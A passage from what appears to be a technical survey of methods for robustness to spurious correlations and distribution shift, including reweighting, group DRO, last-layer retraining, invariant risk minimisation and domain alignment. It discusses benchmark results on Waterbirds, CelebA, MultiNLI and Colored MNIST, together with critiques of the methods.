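A mixed rule could answer "sad" for everyone with light hair and go by expression for everyone else. Its weighted error is 5%, because it misclassifies 10% of two groups that each make up a quarter of the target. The expression rule misclassifies 10% of each of the three groups in the sample, so its weighted error is 7.5%. Weighted ERM therefore selects the mixed rule, although its true error on the target is 30%. The mixed rule misclassifies every happy person with light hair, but the sample has no photographs of such people, so the weighted error doesn't include these mistakes.

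### Why weights can lose their effect in networks

Reweighting influences which mistakes a model makes if it cannot fit every training example. Large networks can usually fit all the examples, and once the loss on each one is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 10 changes little.

Byrd and Lipton trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, most of this effect had disappeared. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same answer, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure comes from majority votes of nine networks each, which removes some random variation, so the two figures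 are not strictly comparable. A language model they trained to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly.

These experiments weighted classes instead of groups, but the explanation applies to both. Giving an example a weight of 10 is equivalent to including ten copies of it, and copies do not change the maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent approaches. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave the observation a theoretical basis in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

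Training normally stops long before it reaches this limit, so importance weights can still matter in practice. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their benefit then depends on how they affect the margin and how well they balance source and target. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing the model's squared parameters restored part of the weights' effect. They objected that the developer then controls the minority's influence through the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious relation to the target distribution.

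In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blame the loss function instead of the size of the network. For an example with a large margin m, cross-entropy is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

so the weight only shifts the margin by ln w. In the face example, a minority photograph has 19 times the weight of a majority photograph. Its margin has to be only 2.9 larger for the two to have the same loss, and this difference becomes negligible as all margins grow. Wang and colleagues propose a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m. The minority photograph then needs a margin 19 times as large, however long training continues.

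They prove that the new loss helps in a linear model with two classes of unequal size and far more dimensions than examples. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on balanced test data, while the error with the new loss approaches zero as the sample grows. In tests with neural networks, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Weighting can therefore work in large networks. But the theorem uses the cube of the usual weight ratio, which would turn 19:1 into 6,859:1. The original justification for weighting was that it makes the training loss an unbiased estimate of target risk, and this is no longer true with the cubed ratio.

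### Group DRO

Importance weighting requires developers to know the group shares in the target. If they don't, they can prepare for the least favourable shares. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, chooses the model with the lowest loss on its worst group:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\hat R_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\,\max_q\sum_g q_g\,\hat R_g(\theta)$$

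Here θ denotes the model's parameters, R̂_g is the average training loss in group g, and the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. Both sides are equal because the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group.

The algorithm updates the model and the weights in turn. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a group g at random, with equal probability for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
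2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on this example and η_q is a step size. Then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by q_g.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η_q is 0.01, and the network has a loss of 2 on minority examples and 0.1 on majority examples. If the losses stay the same for 100 draws from each group, each minority group ends up with a weight of 0.43 and each majority group with 0.07. As the network improves on the minority groups, their weights grow more slowly.

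Sagawa and colleagues show that if the loss is convex in the parameters, the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed weighting of the examples, although finding that weighting is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, there may be no such weighting. In an artificial two-point example, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

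### Why group DRO needs regularisation

The team tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, which later became standard benchmarks.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 3,498 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 71,629 | 1,387 (blond men) |
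| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation words | 206,175 | 67,376 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so it already satisfies the group DRO objective. For the objective to affect training, the team had to prevent a perfect fit, either by increasing the penalty on squared weights (to 10,000 times its usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA) or by stopping training early. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on test data.

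| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
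| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Under standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues say the same of Waterbirds, but their own figures show a gain of 17 points there. With a strong penalty or early stopping, group DRO improved by a large margin everywhere it was tested, at a cost of at most 3 points of average accuracy compared with ERM in the same setting. (A strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI.)

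Without the new objective, the strong penalty lowered the ERM network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. An ERM network that can't fit every training example fits the minority groups poorly, because they contribute little to the average loss.

Models also generalise less well on small groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO's training and test accuracy on Waterbirds differed by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. The team therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

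A simpler alternative is to draw training examples from all groups equally often, which amounts to giving each group a fixed weight. After tuning, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, close to group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%, because the network overemphasised the rare group and did badly on others. Adapting the weights to the losses therefore mattered most when some groups were harder to fit than others.

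### Subsampling

Developers can also balance the groups by deleting examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Of the 1,000 photographs in the face example, 25 from each group would remain, or 100 in total. Weighting preserves about as much information as 190 photographs would provide. Deletion would remove a larger share of the benchmark datasets, leaving 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA, and 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI.

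The effect of subsampling does not fade during training, because deleting examples, unlike weighting them, changes which points the maximum-margin classifier has to fit. In the balanced sample, the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, so using it does not help a network on average.

### Just Train Twice

Weighting by group, group DRO and subsampling all require a group label for every training example. Someone must suspect a spurious feature and then record its value in thousands of images or texts. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, avoids the need for group labels on training examples by using the mistakes of a first model.

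The developer trains a network with ERM for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong. The developer then trains a second network on the same data, with a higher weight on those examples. If the first network follows the hair rule, its mistakes on 1,000 correctly labelled photographs are exactly the 50 minority examples. Giving them 19 times the weight of the others would balance the sample without group labels.

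The method depends on the first network's mistakes. If that network trains for too long, it may fit every example and leave no mistakes to collect. Wrong labels cause a different problem. If 10% of the labels in the face example are wrong, the hair rule's predictions differ from the labels on 45 correctly labelled minority photographs and 95 wrongly labelled majority photographs. About two thirds of the examples that receive extra weight would then have the wrong label.

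Developers also have to choose how long the first stage lasts and how much extra weight to apply. They normally use validation data with group labels to make these choices, so the method reduces the need for group labels but doesn't remove it.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the observation that a network can encode a feature without relying on it. The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, which the last layer combines into a prediction. The developer trains the whole network with ERM, discards the last layer, and fits a new one on held-out data with the same number of examples from each group. Developers usually repeat this fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

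In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues studied what group DRO changes in a network by comparing worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer with DFR.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69% → 91% | 44% → 89% | 67% → 73% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 91% → 90% | 91% → 91% | 74% → 73% |

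Before retraining, ERM was far behind group DRO on the image datasets. Afterwards they differed by at most 2 points. The ERM network had evidently encoded the core feature about as well as the group DRO network, but its last layer had given too much weight to the spurious one. Izmailov and colleagues found similarly small differences on satellite images and on comments labelled for toxicity.

All of these networks were pretrained on other data, and Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining strongly affects the quality of the features. A network trained from scratch may not encode the core feature as well. DFR also fits its last layer on validation data that other methods use only for tuning, and it needs group labels for that data.

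### SubpopBench

Reweighting and worst-group training performed well in the papers that introduced or studied them, but those papers used different tuning procedures. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark called SubpopBench, which compared 20 methods on 12 datasets under one procedure. They trained more than 10,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data, and reran that combination with three random seeds.

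They also tested the methods without any group labels, where those that need groups have to use the classes instead. The table compares worst-group accuracy in that setting with worst-group accuracy when the groups are known. Most of the known-group results come from SubpopBench and appear in Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*.

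| Method | Waterbirds, groups known / unknown | CelebA, groups known / unknown | MultiNLI, groups known / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% / 69.1% | 62.6% / 57.6% | 66.8% / 66.4% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% / 71.9% | 89.7% / 69.6% | 68.8% / 64.2% |
| Resampling | 77.7% / 70.0% | 87.4% / 74.1% | 72.3% / 66.8% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% / 73.1% | 89.0% / 68.3% | 76.0% / 64.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0% / 71.2% | 70.0% / 48.3% | 69.1% / 65.1% |
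| DFR | 91.0% / 89.0% | 90.4% / 73.7% | 68.5% / 63.8% |

When the groups were known, every method beat ERM on all three datasets, but none was best on all of them. DFR did best on the image datasets but barely beat ERM on MultiNLI, where group DRO was clearly better.

Most of the benefit on CelebA and MultiNLI disappeared without group labels. On MultiNLI, none of the 20 methods beat ERM by more than half a point. Just Train Twice, which trains without group labels, fell below ERM on CelebA when it was also tuned without them. DFR kept its accuracy on Waterbirds, probably because the held-out images show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. Balancing the classes therefore also balanced the groups.

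Group DRO's result on Waterbirds also depends heavily on tuning. It is 78.6% here, but Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4%, and Izmailov and colleagues 90.6%. Park and colleagues list the learning rate and η_q among their settings for this procedure, but no weight penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

Average accuracy is just as hard to compare, because papers compute it differently. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares in the training data, which gives ERM an average of 97.3% on Waterbirds. Group DRO with its best settings lowers this average by a few points. In SubpopBench, which averages over the test images without reweighting, ERM gets 84.1%, group DRO 88.8% and DFR 92.3%. On CelebA, whose test images resemble the training data more closely, group DRO and DFR both lower the average, from 95.1% to about 91–92%.

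Yang and colleagues also tested balancing the data separately for a network's last layer and for its earlier layers. On datasets where spurious correlations dominate, balancing the data for the last layer improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while balancing it for the earlier layers changed that accuracy by −0.3 points. This supports Izmailov's finding for spurious correlations, but the finding does not carry over to every kind of shift. Where some attributes were rare, only balancing the data for the earlier layers helped, by 1.1 points, and where attributes were missing from training, neither kind of balancing helped.

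Some researchers warn against judging models by worst-group accuracy alone. Across their models, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of cases given a certain label that actually belong to it. A chest X-ray model that detects more of the sick patients in a neglected group may therefore also raise more false alarms.

### Tuning without group labels

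Methods that train without group labels usually still need them for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a stopping point from validation data without group labels. On average across six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best available stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy came within 1.8 points of the best.

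Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy works well when the minority group belongs to a class on which the model does poorly. Blond men in CelebA, for example, belong to the much smaller of the two classes. The method would fail in the face example, where validation data from the source have equal numbers of happy and sad faces. The hair rule is right for 95% of each class and the expression rule for 90%, so this method would select the hair rule. A developer therefore cannot rely on worst-class accuracy without some reason to think that the group and the class on which the model does poorly overlap.

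Shen and Zhao estimate the weights without group labels. One of their procedures assumes that the training and validation data come from the same distribution. It overfits one network to each set, then compares the probabilities that the two networks give to a training example's label. If the probabilities are similar, the procedure assumes that the spurious feature agrees with the label and gives the example less weight. This is plausible because a network can predict such examples from the spurious feature even if it has never seen them, whereas it has to memorise many of the exceptions. But an example with a very clear core feature would also get similar probabilities, so they do not prove that the spurious feature is responsible.

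### SCER

Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization (SCER), which Park and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, adds a new term to group DRO. It uses the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the last layer. SCER computes the mean embedding of each group and derives two directions from the means:

- The spurious direction is the average difference between groups that share a label but differ in the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
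- The core direction is the average difference between groups that share the spurious feature but differ in the label, such as waterbirds and landbirds on land.

The training loss then penalises a last layer that follows the spurious direction and rewards one that follows the core direction. Write s and c for how strongly the last layer separates groups along the spurious and core directions, measured relative to the spread of the embeddings. If the embeddings in each group follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and the training data contain almost no minority examples, the worst-group error of an ERM classifier is usually

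$$E_{\text{worst}}=\Phi\left(\frac{s-c}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The error on the majority groups is Φ(−(s + c)/2). With s = 1 and c = 3, these errors are 15.9% and 2.3%. If training reduces s to zero and leaves c unchanged, both become 6.7%. The worst group improves, and the majority groups lose the help of the spurious feature.

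The theorem helps motivate SCER but only partly justifies it. It applies to a linear classifier under extreme correlation, and it uses signed differences between group means, whereas SCER's definition uses their absolute values.

| Dataset | SCER, average / worst group | Best other method on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.1% / 91.2% | 91.0% (DFR) |
| CelebA | 92.7% / 91.4% | 91.4% (ElRep, a penalty on the size of the embeddings) |
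| MultiNLI | 80.4% / 76.8% | 76.0% (group DRO) |

These leads are small compared with the variation between runs, and Park and colleagues took many of the competing results from other papers. In a second comparison, SCER beat group DRO with early stopping by 1.0 point on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 4.4 on MultiNLI. The gain on MultiNLI is the most convincing, since many methods perform poorly on that dataset.

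With a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds has hardly changed since 2020, when group DRO reached 91.4%. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA with plain ERM and DFR by starting from a stronger pretrained network, a ConvNeXt. On Waterbirds, that change raised worst-group accuracy more than any of the newer training objectives did.

### Inferred and missing groups

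SCER needs group labels too, but Park and colleagues also tested it with groups inferred by another algorithm, on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour mostly indicates the wrong class in the test set. When the inferred groups matched the true ones in over 95% of cases, average accuracy was 68.2% for group DRO and 72.6% for SCER, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. When only about 70% matched, accuracy fell to 54.6% for group DRO and 65.1% for SCER. Inferred groups can therefore replace group labels only if they are accurate enough, and how accurate they must be depends on the method.

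Another experiment removed one of the four groups from the training data. The researchers had also flipped 25% of the labels, so a perfect model would score about 75% and guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy with one group missing |
|---|---|
| ERM | 9.7% |
| Reweighting | 10.0% |
| Resampling | 16.3% |
| Group DRO | 44.1% |
| SCER | 59.6% |

Reweighting did no better than ERM, as expected from the calculation with the missing happy faces. SCER can do better because three groups are enough to compute both directions. It can learn the effect of colour from one class and apply it to the other, which works if colour changes the embeddings of both classes in a similar way. Its 59.6% is still well below the 73.6% it reached when all groups were present and the correlation was weaker. The validation set was also balanced between the colours, so the researchers could choose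 settings using examples of the group missing from training. A developer who has no examples of that group could not do this.

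## Can a model be trained to ignore features that vary between environments?

Reweighting and worst-group training require someone to identify the spurious feature and usually to annotate each example for it. Developers often have other information, such as which hospital or country each example came from. If a feature's relation to the label changes between these environments, the relation is probably spurious, and training can penalise a model for relying on it.

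Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with two sets of photographs from different countries. In one set, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the other 90% do. Grass is linked to cows in both sets, but more strongly in the second, whereas cows have the same shape in both countries. Developers usually shuffle their data together before training, which discards the information about how these links differ between sets.

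### Invariant risk minimisation

A small regression problem shows how a relation can vary. A core feature x₁ influences the outcome y, and y influences a spurious feature x₂:

$$x_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad y=x_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad x_2=y+N(0,1)$$

The variance σ² differs between environments. The best linear prediction of y from both features is

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_2$$

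If σ² is 10, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 0.09 and 0.91. If σ² is 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. A regression on x₁ alone has a weight of 1 in every environment. It is less accurate on the training data, but it still works if x₂ is disturbed in the target environment, while the regression on both features can then be wrong by any amount.

ERM on the pooled data gives x₂ a large weight. Group DRO with environments as groups also does, because under some conditions its solution behaves like a minimum of a weighted average of the environments' losses, and minimizing any such average here gives x₂ a large weight.

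Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every environment } e$$

where R_e is the risk in environment e. The constraint requires w to be the best possible classifier on Φ in each environment separately. A representation that includes x₂ fails, because the best weights differ between environments.

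This problem is hard to solve, since each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version replaces the constraints with a penalty. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and the classifier is a single number w that multiplies it and stays fixed at 1:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

If scaling the model's outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The developer chooses the penalty's strength, λ.

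### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a rule based on shape can be right for at most 75% of images. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

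| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape rule | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour. IRM came within about 6 points of the network trained on images without colour, although nobody had specified which feature was spurious.

The penalty for using colour is small. Suppose a model uses only colour and outputs the log-odds that fit the pooled data, where colour is right 85% of the time. Its scores, 1.73 and −1.73, are too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second. The gradients are therefore 0.087 and −0.087, and the penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A shape rule has the same accuracy in both environments and no penalty, but its total cross-entropy loss is higher, at 1.12 against 0.85. Its loss plus λ times the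 penalty is therefore lower than this colour rule's only if λ is above about 19.

IRM lost almost 17 points of accuracy on the training environments. Even the best shape rule would do worse than a colour rule in a target environment where colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between stability and average performance. How much stability is worth having depends on how large a shift the developer wants to guard against.

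### How many environments IRM needs

Two environments may not be enough when there are several spurious features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a setting with unlimited data from each environment. The label y is 1 or −1, and every feature is normally distributed around a multiple of y. This multiple is the same everywhere for core features but depends on the environment for spurious features, which they call "environmental".

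Suppose the spurious features are hair colour and background, each coded as a number with a variance of 1. In the first environment, their means are 0.9y and 0.3y, where y is the label. In the second, they are 0.3y and 0.9y. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, so neither satisfies IRM's constraint on its own. But their sum has a mean of 1.2y and a variance of 2 in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both, and the sum satisfies the constraint.

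A core feature with a mean of y and a variance of 1 gives 84.1% accuracy on its own. Adding the sum of the two spurious features raises this to 90.5% in both training environments, so IRM's objective favours the model that uses the sum. If both spurious correlations reverse in the target environment, that model's accuracy drops to 58.5%.

A third environment would generally remove this solution, because usually no combination of two features is stable across three environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general rule when the observed input is a linear function of the features. If there are more environments than spurious features, any non-trivial solution that satisfies IRM's constraint uses only core features, apart from degenerate cases. If the number of environments is equal to or smaller than the number of spurious features, and the means are linearly independent, some solution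 that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best core-only model.

They also show that a model can satisfy the constraint with spurious features alone. If the means of the spurious features in the example were twice as large, a classifier using only the sum of those features would be right 95.5% of the time in training but 4.5% of the time after a reversal. A classifier using only the core feature would be right 84.1% of the time in training.

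Arjovsky and colleagues had given a condition for linear models that requires roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of observed inputs and r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent features it keeps). For 10,000 pixels and a rank of 10, that is 10,990 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition is much easier to meet because it depends on the number of spurious features instead of the number of pixels, but a problem with 90 spurious features would still need 91 environments. The coloured digits have one spurious feature and two environments, which fits this condition, although the theorem does not formally cover the neural network in that experiment.

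### When the input is a non-linear function of the features

Having many training environments no longer ensures that a model ignores spurious features if the input can be an arbitrary function of the features, as it may be for photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only core features in a region close to the training environments and uses all features everywhere else. Its penalty is nearly the same as that of a model that uses only core features everywhere, because almost no training inputs fall outside the region. With 1,000 spurious features and one choice of the region's size, fewer than one in 30 trillion do.

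In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, this model makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, its error can exceed 97%. Similar results hold for several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments.

The theorem proves that such a model exists and has a very low penalty, but not that gradient descent will find it. IRM may have avoided this failure on the coloured digits because every combination of colour and shape occurs in the training images, and the test environment only changes how often each one occurs. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in their setting. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but it does not contradict the results on the digits.

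A method that penalises differences in risk between environments can penalise a classifier based on core features if the distribution of those features changes. Suppose such a classifier misjudges 5% of sharp photographs and 25% of blurred ones. Its error is 7% in an environment where 10% of photographs are blurred and 15% in one where half are, so the method would penalise it even though it uses the right features. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) reports that shifts in the core features harm existing invariant-learning methods, and proposes reweighting the examples to correct for them.

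### Aligning the distributions of representations

Another family of methods tries to make the distribution of representations the same in every environment, without using labels to match them, so that a classifier receives similar inputs wherever it is used. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) train a second network to predict the environment from the representation, and train the representation to prevent this. CORAL instead matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments. Some versions of these methods use unlabelled examples from the target environment.

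The usual justification is a bound from the work of Ben-David and colleagues (2007 and 2010). In the form that Arjovsky and colleagues give, it is

$$\text{Error}_T(w\circ\Phi)\le\text{Error}_S(w\circ\Phi)+\text{Distance}\big(\Phi(X_S),\Phi(X_T)\big)+\lambda^*$$

where S is the source and T is the target. The joint-error term λ\* is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the set can reach on the representation. (It has nothing to do with the λ in IRM.) Training can reduce the first two terms. Many papers treat the third as a constant, but it depends on Φ, and nobody can calculate it without labels from the target.

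In the face example, half of all faces have dark hair in both the source and the target, so a representation that contains only hair colour is already perfectly aligned across the two.

| Representation | Source error | Distance | λ\* | Bound on target error | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 10% | 0 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Hair colour | 5% | 0 | 55% | 60% | 50% |

Hair colour is the better representation on the first two terms alone, but its joint error is high. The relation between hair colour and label differs between the distributions, so no classifier that uses only hair colour works well on both. Alignment does not help because it compares only how common each hair colour is in the two distributions.

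Forcing representations to have the same distribution in every environment can do harm when label frequencies differ. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source in which 50% of examples are positive and a target in which 90% are. If the representations have the same distribution across the two, the classifier predicts "positive" equally often in each. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore calls only 50% of target examples positive, so it is right on at most 60% of them. (The paper gives 20%, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.) Training on the source without matching the distributions could have worked. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) also proves that models with invariant representations are prone to error when label frequencies change.

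Aligning the representations separately for each label avoids some of these problems. It would discard colour in the coloured digits, because the share of red images with a given label varies between environments. But it can also discard a useful core feature. If one environment has more sevens and fewer eights, the distribution of shapes within the label "5–9" changes, even though the relation between shape and label stays the same.

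### Purified Learning

Li and colleagues, whose hair example is used throughout these sections, designed an alignment method for small datasets called Purified Learning. It uses a second, larger dataset that has labels for a task-irrelevant feature but needs none for the task. In their main experiments, the task is to recognise facial expressions, and the second dataset is CelebA, which has more than 200,000 celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour.

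If hair colour is independent of expression in CelebA, the portraits that share one hair colour contain the same mix of expressions as the whole collection. Any difference between the representations of these two sets must then come from hair colour or something related to it, so a representation that contains only expression would show no difference.

Li and colleagues measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the representation is a single number, 1 for dark hair and 0 for light hair, its average is 1 among dark-haired people and 0.5 in a balanced collection, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. If the number encodes only expression, the distance is zero.

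Real representations have 128 numbers, and a network called the discriminator estimates the distance by learning to give different scores to the two sets. Each round of training has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of portraits with one hair colour and a batch from the whole collection, and update the discriminator to separate their scores.
2. Draw a batch of photographs from the expression dataset, and train the classifier and the representation to predict their expressions.
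3. Update the representation to raise the discriminator's scores for the same photographs.

Steps 2 and 3 happen three times per round. Step 3 changes the representation using only the expression photographs, so it does not minimise the distance directly. The equations and the printed algorithm also give the discriminator opposite signs, so the expression photographs move towards the portraits with one hair colour under the equations, but towards the whole collection under the algorithm.

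### The bound for Purified Learning

Li and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the error γ, the average difference between the classifier's output and that of an ideal classifier:

$$\gamma_{\text{test}}\le\gamma_{\text{train}}+2K\cdot\mathrm{WD}(\mathbb R_{\text{test}},\mathbb R_{\text{train}})$$

WD is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the test and training representations. Both classifiers must be K-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the representation changes each classifier's output by at most K times as much. The difference between their outputs then changes by at most 2K times as much as the representation, so the average difference changes by at most 2K times WD from one distribution to the other.

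This bound has no joint-error term because it assumes that one ideal classifier is right for both distributions. A representation that contains only hair colour violates this assumption. With that representation, the Wasserstein distance between source and target is zero and the source error is 5%. If the bound applied, target error would be at most about 5%, but it is actually 50%.

The method also estimates a different distance from the one in the bound. The bound compares test data with training data, while the discriminator compares images of one hair colour with all of CelebA. This helps in the face example because the discriminator would detect a hair-only representation, which the distance in the bound does not reveal. But it means that the theorem does not explain why the method should work.

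### Purified Learning's results

Li and colleagues used three small facial expression datasets: CK+ with 927 images, MMI with 639 and Oulu with 1,440. They trained on one and tested on another, which gives six pairs for each type of network.

| Network | ERM, average | Purified Learning, average | Better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40.6% | 44.2% | 6 / 0 / 0 |
| ResNet34 | 56.5% | 58.0% | 4 / 1 / 1 |
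| VGG19 | 55.7% | 57.8% | 5 / 1 / 0 |

The method beat ERM in 15 of 18 comparisons. It lost when ResNet34 was trained on MMI and tested on Oulu, with 42.4% accuracy against ERM's 44.9%, and it tied for ResNet34 and VGG19 from CK+ to MMI. The paper reports 14 wins out of 18 because it also compares the method with three others that use hair labels. Four of the 15 gains over ERM were smaller than one percentage point, and the results have no error bars. On 639 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2 points even if the images are independent, so the consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any single gain.

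The gains may not come from ignoring hair colour. Li and colleagues note that hair is mostly black in CK+ and brown in Oulu. If almost everyone in a training set has the same hair colour, hair colour cannot be strongly linked to expression there. The method may instead have helped by, for example, making the networks less sensitive to general differences between people.

An experiment with a different label gives the theory some support. When the researchers replaced hair colour with CelebA's "smiling" label, the averages fell to 34.7%, 54.7% and 52.9%, all below ERM. The gain evidently doesn't come from the extra portraits alone, and removing a core feature does harm, as expected. A control with randomly assigned labels would test more directly whether hair colour matters.

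The method also assumes that hair colour and expression are independent in CelebA, which Li and colleagues do not test. Hair colour is strongly linked to gender in CelebA, since few of the men are blond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women smile in 55% of portraits and men in 40%, and that women make up 95% of blond people but 60% of the whole collection. About 54% of blond people would then be smiling, compared with 49% overall. If a representation captured only smiling, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets would be about 0.05 instead of zero, so the discriminator could use smiling, a core feature, to tell them apart. CelebA has labels for both hair colour and smiling, so developers can check whether the two are independent before using the method.

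Li and colleagues instead judge a label irrelevant to a task if training a network on that label first makes it worse at the task. Hair colour is irrelevant by this test, because pretraining on it lowered the average for all three networks. But pretraining on a label can hurt performance on a task even when that label correlates with the task's labels.

In another experiment, the irrelevant feature was background colour. Networks learned digits from MNIST, where the background is always black. Purified Learning raised average accuracy from ERM's 29.3% to 45.1% on MNIST-M, which has coloured backgrounds, and from 17.3% to 22.3% on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. DANN did worse than ERM on both. The comparison with ERM on SVHN is not quite fair, because the discriminator's second set mixed images from MNIST and SVHN. When the networks were trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST,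 DANN reached 65.9%, Purified Learning 60.6% and ERM 57.4%.

### DomainBed

Researchers had proposed dozens of methods for learning from several environments, often testing them with different networks and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed and compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks. They chose settings using held-out images from the training environments.

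| Method | Average of seven datasets | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, tuned on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
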